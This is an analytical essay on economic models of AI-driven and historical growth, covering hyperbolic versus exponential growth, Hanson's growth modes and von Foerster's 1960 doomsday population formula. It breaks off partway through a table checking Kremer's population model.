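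The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar objection in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting growth to become literally infinite. Solomonoff's model does provide one, though its assumptions may be wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, as the simplest economic models of innovation would predict.

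Felten's second post for CITP has a better argument. Computer power grew exponentially for decades, and the algorithms for playing chess improved at a similar pace. Yet chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. Felten asked what would happen if machine design followed the same pattern, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear improvement in its ability to design other machines.

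The speed of progress would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, the same kind of relation as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". Felten calculated that intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess ratings also do not measure how quickly a designer can finish a given job, which is the important measure for machine design.

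Felten admitted that nobody could be sure whether machine design resembles chess, though he found it very plausible. He put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) likewise argues that such predictions rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He criticises the hypothesis that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Fast enough exponential growth could also produce that result, so the hypothesis does not require hyperbolic growth.

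### Automated research in economic models

Economists can partly quantify this argument because they have records of how fast research spending and productivity have grown. In their usual models, an economy can invest in more factories but not in more people. AI that could do any human job would remove this limit, because companies could buy more AI workers as they now buy machines.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. An earlier version covered results ranging from a moderate acceleration to output that approaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg had already written that increasing returns easily make growth models reach infinity in this way, so the real issue is whether a model that closely matches reality would do so.

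In a 2018 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. According to the summary in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they argued that automating research could raise the growth rate or even lead to a singularity, but that tasks that are essential and hard to improve could hold the economy back. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

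Suppose machines do 95 per cent of the work on a research project instantly, and people must still do the other 5 per cent at the old speed. The project then finishes twenty times as fast, and making the machines better at their share cannot speed it up further. Growth could therefore remain limited even if almost all the work is automated. The model allows very different futures, and its main weakness as a forecast is that nobody knows which tasks cannot be automated, or for how long.

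Erdil and Besiroglu's own argument starts from a simple equation for output Y:

Y = AK^β

K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A is productivity, which depends on the state of technology. β measures how much output rises when K rises. If a country doubled all its factories and workers, it could presumably make twice as much, so β would be 1. Shortages of land or energy could make β smaller.

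Research raises A, but Erdil and Besiroglu assume that each improvement is harder than the last. They take their estimate of the difficulty from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research effort had to double every thirteen years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. For the American economy as a whole, the estimated return to research is about 0.32, which means that in steady growth, productivity rises about a third as fast as research effort.

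This return is too low for research alone to produce an explosion, as Hanson's objection would suggest. But if AI can do all the work, growth also makes it possible to buy more machines and more AI workers. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the two effects together exceed 1:

0.32 + β > 1

β therefore has to be above 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by 60 per cent. Doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by 25 per cent. Together these effects double output, which pays for another doubling of everything. With a larger β, output more than doubles, and each round comes sooner.

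This is a good answer to the claim that the growing difficulty of research must prevent an explosion. The weakest step is applying 0.32, which Bloom and colleagues estimated from an economy with human researchers, to a far larger population of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that they are using economic models in conditions where no one has tested them.

### Explosive growth that is only exponential

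Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive growth" as an increase in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year, measured from its previous peak. Such growth need not be hyperbolic. If an economy grew steadily at 30 per cent a year, its output would double every 2.6 years but never become infinite.

The second model leaves out technological progress and assumes that doubling both workers and machines exactly doubles output. Companies keep investing in AI workers and equipment, so output grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much an AI worker costs.

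To estimate that cost, they put the human brain at about 10^15 calculations per second. At the hardware prices they assume, that much computing power costs about $15,000. The economy would then grow by more than 30 per cent a year if it saved at least a fifth of its income, which many countries have done. The hardest assumption to justify is that AI software can use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

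Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about even. They warn against high confidence in that estimate, partly because governments might restrict AI and because land, energy or other inputs might run short.

### Does the result rest on a knife edge?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond calls the predicted explosion "a trivial consequence" of fragile assumptions. Like Solow, he objects that a slight change in the returns to capital determines whether growth fades or reaches infinity, a sensitivity economists call a "knife edge".

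The description fits steady exponential growth better than explosive growth, because only steady exponential growth requires an exact value of β. Erdil and Besiroglu's explosion occurs at any β above 0.68, which is a wide range. But Hammond is right that the outcome changes completely at that boundary, so an error in the estimates could matter a great deal.

Hammond particularly doubts that the return of 0.32 would survive a huge increase in the number of researchers, and he expects it to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it reached zero, growth would be hyperbolic only if doubling the machines and AI workers more than doubled output. With β = 1, growth would be exponential. He doesn't estimate how fast the return would fall, but Bloom and colleagues' figure cannot rule out his prediction, because such a large machine population would be far outside their data.

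Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one part of the economy may not carry over to the whole. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza ever more efficiently, but customers eventually get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. Similarly, a city that attracts talented people may grow faster while the places they leave grow more slowly.

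He also objects that somebody must want what the machines produce. If owners spent all their income on building more machines, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. This objection is less convincing as an early limit on growth, because investment also counts as output, and growth could continue for as long as owners expected new machines to earn a return.

Hammond writes that an intelligence explosion is coming and that scientific progress will accelerate. But he expects a series of S-shaped curves that add up to a large, temporary speed-up, after which the economy settles at a higher steady growth rate. He finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 per cent a year lasting for long.

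### Several feedback loops

A model with a single equation may not predict an explosion that occurs when several kinds of research speed one another up. Sandberg describes a model in which both existing technology and capital contribute to new technology. Even with a fixed population, growth can become infinite if the exponents on these two contributions add up to more than 1. If technology had an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.4, for instance, neither could cause an explosion alone, but together they could.

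*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and the resulting economic growth pays for more research. They find that growth becomes superexponential if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

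Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of technology takes twice as much research as the last. Better software makes researchers 1.6 times as productive, which is not enough on its own to keep up. But better chips also raise research output by 15 per cent, and extra spending raises it by another 15 per cent. Together, the three effects multiply research output by about 2.1, more than the twofold increase required, so the next doubling comes sooner.

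Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, matched to recent trends in AI, in which machines do all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. The researchers find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, which partly answers the objection based on the Baumol effect.

Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple. One of its starting assumptions is that software research is fully automated, so the six-year figure is not a forecast from today. The result also depends on how strongly each sector actually helps the others.

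Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 per cent for better software alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. These odds are judgements supported by qualitative arguments, and they show that even people who take an explosion seriously are uncertain about the software loop.

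### How many researchers can work at once?

In nearly all these models, research can speed up without limit as researchers are added. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one team. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

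Economists already allow for some duplication, for example by assuming that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. But they usually assume that each further doubling helps by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements one after another.

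Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. He gives three possible outcomes after machines take over research:

1. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard prediction of an explosion holds.
2. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but takes longer.
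3. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

In AI research, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at once, but it does not speed up calculations that must be done in order. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. These limits strengthen More's old objection that a superfast mind would still have to wait for experiments.

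Machines would be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, since new copies could start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large jump in how many researchers can work together, but there would still be a limit. AI systems might also develop better judgement about which experiments to run, which could speed up research without adding researchers.

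Trammell still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that people cannot establish this, or estimate when it would happen, from past returns to research alone. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay this.

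## Why did Robin Hanson describe history as a series of exponentials?

Hanson described history as a series of exponentials mainly because that pattern fitted his figures for world product much better than a hyperbola did. It also agreed with the work of economists, who usually treat growth within one period as exponential, and of historians, who often divide human history into hunting, farming and industry. On this view, a singularity is a jump from one steady growth rate to a much higher one, and the world economy has already made at least two such jumps.

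He developed the view in three papers that he began in 1998. The earliest of them pictures the singularity differently.

### Impatience as a limit on growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, Hanson (1998) asked what would make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled about every two years for half a century. He treated growth as a market for investment, in which technology determines how many projects are worth doing and people decide how much capital to invest based on the return.

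People want a return because they would rather have things now. Hanson put this impatience at 3 per cent a year, so a benefit 23 years away counts for half as much as the same benefit today. He thought evolution had set the rate, since a parent who gives something up for a child a generation later helps someone who shares only half the parent's genes. People who expect to be richer want a higher return, because extra goods will matter less to them then. With consumption per person growing at 2 per cent a year, as in 1995, the required return comes to 5 per cent.

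In what Hanson called the slow growth mode, better technology leads people to save more but barely raises the return on investment. Projects that promise more than the usual return attract competitors, who use up the extra profit racing to be first. In the fast mode, people already invest almost all they can, so only the world's wealth limits investment. Better technology then raises the return, and growth can become very fast.

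The switch depends on the savings fraction, which is the share of capital that people use to make more capital, adjusted for how much of the return goes to the investors themselves. Call it f. If population keeps growing at its 1995 rate of 1.4 per cent a year, Hanson's equations give

growth rate = 1.6% × f / (1 − f)

At f = 68 per cent, his estimate for 1995, total consumption grows by 3.4 per cent a year. At 90 per cent it would grow by 14 per cent, and at 99 per cent by 158 per cent. He estimated that f was 13 per cent in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825 and 50 per cent in 1905. At that rate of increase, about a fifth of a percentage point a year, f would reach 100 per cent around 2150.

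Growth in this first model therefore becomes infinite at some point. If f climbs to 100 per cent in a straight line, the growth rate near the end rises as it does on a hyperbola with e of about 1/8. Hanson concluded only that very fast growth in about a century and a half was "possible, though not obvious". The trend also rests on little data. His figure for 1750 comes from two countries, and he called it very crude.

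Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring the date forward. It would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone was making, which would mean improving almost every kind of capital at once. Even if power stations could produce electricity for almost nothing, he expected only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

### Machines as workers

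By September 1998 Hanson had analysed a technology that might be broad enough, machine intelligence. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he supposed that computers become cheap and capable enough to do most human jobs. At first they do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. Each job makes the others more valuable, so at this stage cheaper computers raise human wages. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

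In his main example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.25 per cent, 1 per cent more computers raises it by 0.02 per cent, and 1 per cent more of all other capital raises it by 0.5 per cent. Population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology improves by 1 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. While people do the jobs, the growth rate in per cent is

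(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

and output doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do the jobs, companies can buy labour at the falling price of computers, so labour's 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

Output then doubles every 18 months, but this result is sensitive to the inputs. If labour, computers and other capital each count for a fifth more, and general technology improves more slowly so that the starting growth rate is unchanged, output doubles in less than six months. If people keep a fifth of labour's role, perhaps because customers like human service, it doubles every 27 months.

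The shift from human to machine labor could be quick. Hanson ranked all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. If people's advantage at the 75th percentile is three times their advantage at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in about four years. People who owned a share of the capital could still grow richer while wages collapsed.

Growth after the changeover is exponential in this model because Hanson assumed diminishing returns, as he wrote, "to avoid super-exponential growth". In one variation he let technology improve as producers gained experience. Reducing the role of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 no steady growth rate was possible, and growth kept accelerating. He set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative, so the model can't be evidence that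 growth after a singularity would settle at a constant rate.

The two papers also seem to disagree about whether one technology could cause the jump. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, an email forwarding Hanson's new essay "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing", asked how Hanson reconciled them. The essay partly answers this by arguing that 70 per cent of the world's income is spent on human labour, so machines that replaced it would affect almost every investment, whereas cheap energy or land would not. This satisfies Hanson's requirement that the technology have broad effects, but it doesn't address his earlier point that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very useful technology.

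### Two million years of world product

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned from theory to the historical record. He revised the paper several times, and the figures here come from the May 2000 version unless another date is given. Earlier researchers had fitted curves to world population, but Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a long period.

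Nobody measured world product before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated earlier values from population, using a simple relation between how fast a poor population grows and how much each person consumes. Hanson took De Long's series but replaced its figures from before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

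Hanson first tried adding exponentials together. Each term represents a part of the economy that grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part can be too small to notice for a long time, but eventually it outgrows the rest and sets the growth rate of the whole. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8 per cent, and three gave a visibly worse fit.

The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004. Hanson also had reason to distrust hyperbolas in general, because earlier ones had become notorious for predicting an infinite human population early in the twenty-first century.

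One of the four exponentials, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no familiar era. Hanson thought it served only to smooth the change from farming to industry, so he dropped it and joined the other three with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. The average error fell slightly, to 1.7 per cent.

| Mode | Doubling time, four added terms | Began to dominate | Doubling time, three joined terms | Began to dominate |
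|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers, whereas a hyperbola needs at most three. A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit the data more closely, so the gap between 10 per cent and 1.8 per cent is weaker evidence than it appears.

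A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* raises the related problem that any curve fits history if its proponent calls the deviations errors without saying what the errors should look like. Hanson minimised the errors but did not say how large they should be. He noticed that most of them came from ups and downs lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which none of his terms describes.

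### How one mode takes over from another

The joining formula is one that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the size of the old mode and y the size of the new one, the combined economy is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the formula adds the modes. When a is very large, it gives the larger mode, so the economy switches instantly. When a is close to zero, the switch is extremely slow.

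The growth rate of the combined economy is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, in which the new mode, y, has weight y^a / (x^a + y^a). If the new mode is ten times as large as the old one, its weight is 91 per cent when a = 1, 99.6 per cent when a = 2.4, and only 55 per cent when a = 0.094.

Hanson's computer fit gave a value of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He read the high value as a sign of substitution, since hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. The low value suggested that farming and industry complemented each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made goods that improved farming.

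With these values, the weight of farming rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings of the farming economy. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years, but that is 68 doublings at its final rate. Measured in doublings, the Industrial Revolution was the more gradual change.

In the three-mode model, industry doesn't overtake the old mode until 2020, and its doubling time is 6.3 years, though the world economy had never grown that fast. Hanson explained this gap by saying that the economy was still in the middle of a long transition, so it doubled only about every 15 years.

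If that were right, growth should have kept speeding up. The formula implies a doubling time of about 19 years in 1950 and 14 years in 2000. But Hanson later wrote that growth was relatively steady from 1950 to 2003. Even the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which reports gradual acceleration over the long record, describes the most recent four decades as a period of slowing growth. The 6.3-year figure is therefore doubtful, and the forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on it.

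### The forecast of a two-week doubling time

Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would resemble earlier ones. He added an older era to get three jumps to compare. In that era, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times as fast as brains had, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the same factors gives 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

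The four-term model fits the same data with nearly the same average error, but it is much less precise. Its jumps differ more in size because the unnamed mode splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps. Its forecasts for the next doubling time are about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Together, the two models' forecasts range from less than two weeks to four years.

The date is even less certain. Hanson asked when industry would have doubled world product as many times as an earlier mode had. In the three-mode model, comparing industry with hunting and farming gave 1996 and 1976, which had already passed, while comparing it with brains gave 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

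He then tested the models using only data up to 1900. The four-term model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase because it predicted that industry would become dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates.

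The first of those results is impressive, but the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, and both models already contained an industrial term. The test shows that they could follow a jump that had already begun. Forecasting the next mode is more like trying in 1700 to predict industry from the records of hunters and farmers, and Hanson did not report such a test.

His own forecasts also changed a good deal. Hanson (1998) announced an early version of the paper that June in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, giving a range from one month to four years. His September paper on machine intelligence cited the same work for a median forecast of a jump around 2025, though he warned of large uncertainties.

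| When he stated it | When the jump might come | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Within 50 years | One month to four years |
| September 1998 | Around 2025 | One to two years |
| May 2000 | Within a century | Perhaps as short as two weeks |
| December 2000 | Within a century | Days, not years |
| 2004 essay | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |

The year 2025 has passed, and the world economy is nowhere near doubling every two years.

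The December 2000 version keeps the same two models but is more cautious about their implications. In May, Hanson found it hard to escape the conclusion that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change. A later text of the paper, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, changes this to "could see". In the December abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

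### A singularity that has happened before

Hanson was slow to accept the word "singularity" for his own forecast. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself*, a March 2000 post to a mailing list, Hanson (2000) said his revised paper basically predicted a singularity in the next century. Eight years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he explained what he meant by the word to a wider audience of engineers.

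There he described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by very rapid change. By that standard, there have been at least two, the move to farming and the Industrial Revolution. Growth was finite before and after each. Such an event also need not be unknowable, which fits Hanson's earlier objections to Vinge's opaque wall. He used ordinary economics to work out what wages, rents and interest rates might be like after one.

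Hanson wrote that fire, writing and computers each appeared within an era and did not change its basic growth rate, and the same is true of most inventions. A large improvement in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only a little, and the world economy has more parts than any other system people have made. Hanson therefore expected it to grow smoothly most of the time, and thought only something that affected nearly everything could change its growth rate.

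His candidate was again machine labour, most likely whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate each cell, then run the simulation on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less. Companies could then make trained workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of those workers would fall with the cost of computing, and computers would improve faster because more people and machines were using and studying them.

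Hanson stressed that this forecast does not depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent. They only have to do most of the important mental work as well as people do. His singularity could therefore happen without the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential, and without Good's chain of machines designing better machines.

The figures in Hanson's article are slightly inconsistent. He wrote that past jumps had multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, and that the economy, which doubled about every 15 years, might soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month follows only if he started from the six-year doubling time of his older model, which the article does not mention.

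In the 2004 essay, Hanson illustrated how quickly growth could accelerate. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, and growth were 6 per cent in 2040, it might be 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. People who waited for proof before arranging an income other than wages might be too late.

Hanson later called the published article's opening a bit too bold. It has him expecting an upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his last draft, he had written only that one "may" come and that it would be "just as dramatic".

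### Can two jumps predict a third?

The growth rate of world product has jumped twice in Hanson's data, and two cases are little evidence of what another jump would be like. His third case comes from the size of the largest animal brain, which is not a measure of output. He conceded that the two were not directly comparable, but included brains because people could not begin to multiply until some animal had a brain of human size. In 2004 he went back further and added the expansion of the universe, which has barely doubled once.

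*A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason to think that growth modes follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* expresses similar uncertainty about how much weight to give very long trends compared with recent, slower growth.

Hanson replied in 2008 that people would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, but that ignoring the only patterns available also seemed foolish. He said elsewhere that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as crazy beforehand. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a two-week doubling time just because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't support two weeks over two years, or the expectation of a jump at all.

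The early data are a further weakness. Before the last few centuries, "world product" is little more than an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income near subsistence. For the whole hunting era, Hanson had two population estimates and a total of about four million people at its end. Those figures imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years in the first part of the era and 250,000 in the second, which is close to steady growth. But with so few points, growth could have followed almost any path between them. The genetic study behind them had only failed to reject exponential growth.

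A mode might also be just a name for a period when growth happened to be steady. Hanson wrote in 2004 that people were "still pretty ignorant about the causes" of the earlier transitions, but he offered two ideas. One was that each new mode needs an economy of a certain size. Farming may need a dense enough population of hunters, and industry may need enough farmers. The other was that a new mode should already be growing at its own fast rate on a small scale before it takes over.

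Hanson found a possible example in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. He suggested that the industrial mode might really be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, but wrote that the matching doubling times suggested this only weakly. His paper also lists measures of science that doubled every 10 or 20 years, and with several to choose from, one could match by chance.

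Hanson also had to explain why the growth rate stayed steady between jumps. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he wrote that two forces compete within each era: innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. He did not explain why these forces should cancel out for seven thousand years of farming and then do so again at a much higher growth rate. Solow found the same knife-edge balance in models of steady growth.

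In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restated his forecast that within a century or so, and over about five years, the economy would shift to doubling every month or faster. He also tried to test his growth modes against archaeology. He argued that if the move to farming resembled the Industrial Revolution, growth should have risen smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, whereas many scholars had believed in a burst of modern behaviour 50,000 years ago. He welcomed new finds that pointed to slower change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages.

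These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't favour steps over a hyperbola, which would also produce gradual change. They also fit poorly with his earlier formula, in which a value of 2.4 would have kept growth below twice its hunting rate until about 8000 BC. One reader of the post complained that after a century, most people who remembered the forecast would be dead.

Hanson's series of exponentials roughly follows a hyperbola, even though its growth rate rises in steps rather than continuously. In his three-mode model, world product grew by a factor of about 2^9 during the hunting mode before the growth rate rose by a factor of about 2^8. It then grew by a factor of nearly 2^8 during the farming mode before the rate rose by a factor of about 2^7. On average, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to world product, as it does on a hyperbola with an exponent e of about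 0.9.

If such jumps went on forever, the economy would also reach infinite size at a finite date. Suppose each new mode lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the last. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, so the next mode would double every 15 days and last about four and a half months. The one after that would last less than a day, and all the later ones together would last about nine minutes.

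Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect a series of this kind to continue forever. He expected the economy to run into physical limits, and he did not think they were far beyond the next jump. Even a growth mode in which the economy doubled only every two years would end after forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings.

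## Has human history followed a hyperbolic curve?

World population stayed close to a hyperbola for most of the past two thousand years, then left it in the second half of the twentieth century. Growth in world product has also accelerated over the long run, but the early figures are too rough to show whether it sped up steadily or in a few jumps.

### The doomsday curve

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, roughly as in Verhulst's logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception because they can talk to one another and cooperate. A larger population could then protect itself better against nature, and its growth rate would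 rise.

They let the growth rate rise as a power of the population and asked a computer-style question of the historical record, namely which power fitted best. Their data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. In the notation used earlier, e is about 1.01, so this is almost exactly a strong hyperbola. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7 per cent.

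The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs 2026).

The three also extended the curve into the past. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, but it puts the first person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They claimed that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

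Von Foerster and his co-authors expected technology to keep everyone fed, but wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death." To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady, which would require cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

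### When population left the curve

The date, 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year population estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the date at which the population becomes infinite is moved five and a half years later and the other numbers stay the same, the formula still gives about 27 billion people in 2025.

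For three decades, though, the formula did well. It predicted a population of five billion in 1989, and according to TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026), the actual population reached that number two years earlier, in July 1987. After that, the formula's dates were too early. It predicted six billion in 1996, seven billion in 2000 and eight billion in 2003, but the population reached those numbers in 1999, 2011 and 2022.

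The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* shows the population still slightly ahead of the equation's prediction in 1994. The actual and predicted populations crossed at about that time, so small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, puts the peak at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963, though Roodman puts it in 1968. The formula implied growth of only 1.5 per cent in 1960, but 2 per cent by 1977 and 3.8 per cent by 2000. In the 1960s the population therefore grew faster than the formula implied, and it built up a lead that took decades to disappear. In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World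 Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total was still ahead of the formula, but the growth rate had been falling for about twenty years.

The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that the hyperbola had consistently been more accurate than conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. So a curve can give the best available forecasts for decades and still be completely wrong about where growth is heading.

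Cohen attributes the failure to the fact that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula, but in the paper von Foerster and his two co-authors urged people to do so. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the world's birth rate is slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut they called for.

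The world's population should grow by 0.83 per cent in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the UN's 2024 figures. The United Nations (2024) expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

### Why would more people make growth faster?

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation by combining two older claims. The first is that a larger population has more ideas. The second, from Malthus, is that better technology lets the land feed more people, and the population grows until everyone is as poor as before.

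A simplified version needs two equations. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. Suppose that output is A times p to the power 2/3, so that extra workers on the same land add less and less. (The power 2/3 is only an example.) Output per person is then A divided by the cube root of p. If population growth always pushes this back to a subsistence level s, then

p = (A/s)³

and technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people.

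The second equation describes ideas. Suppose that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that anyone can copy it. A better plough design helps every farmer who hears of it, however many others use it. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people:

A′/A = gp

where g is a constant. Since the population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms, its growth rate is 3gp, and

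p′ = 3gp²

This is the strong hyperbola.

Kremer tested this prediction on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that it held for most of history. DeLong (1998) reports that in Kremer's calculations the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population until 1950. The table gives a rough check using the figures DeLong lists. The typical population is the geometric mean of the figures at the start and end of each period. The last column is the growth rate divided by that population in billions, which should be constant if Kremer's equation is exactly right.

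| Period | Growth per year | Typical population | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 0.03% | 14 million | 1.98 |
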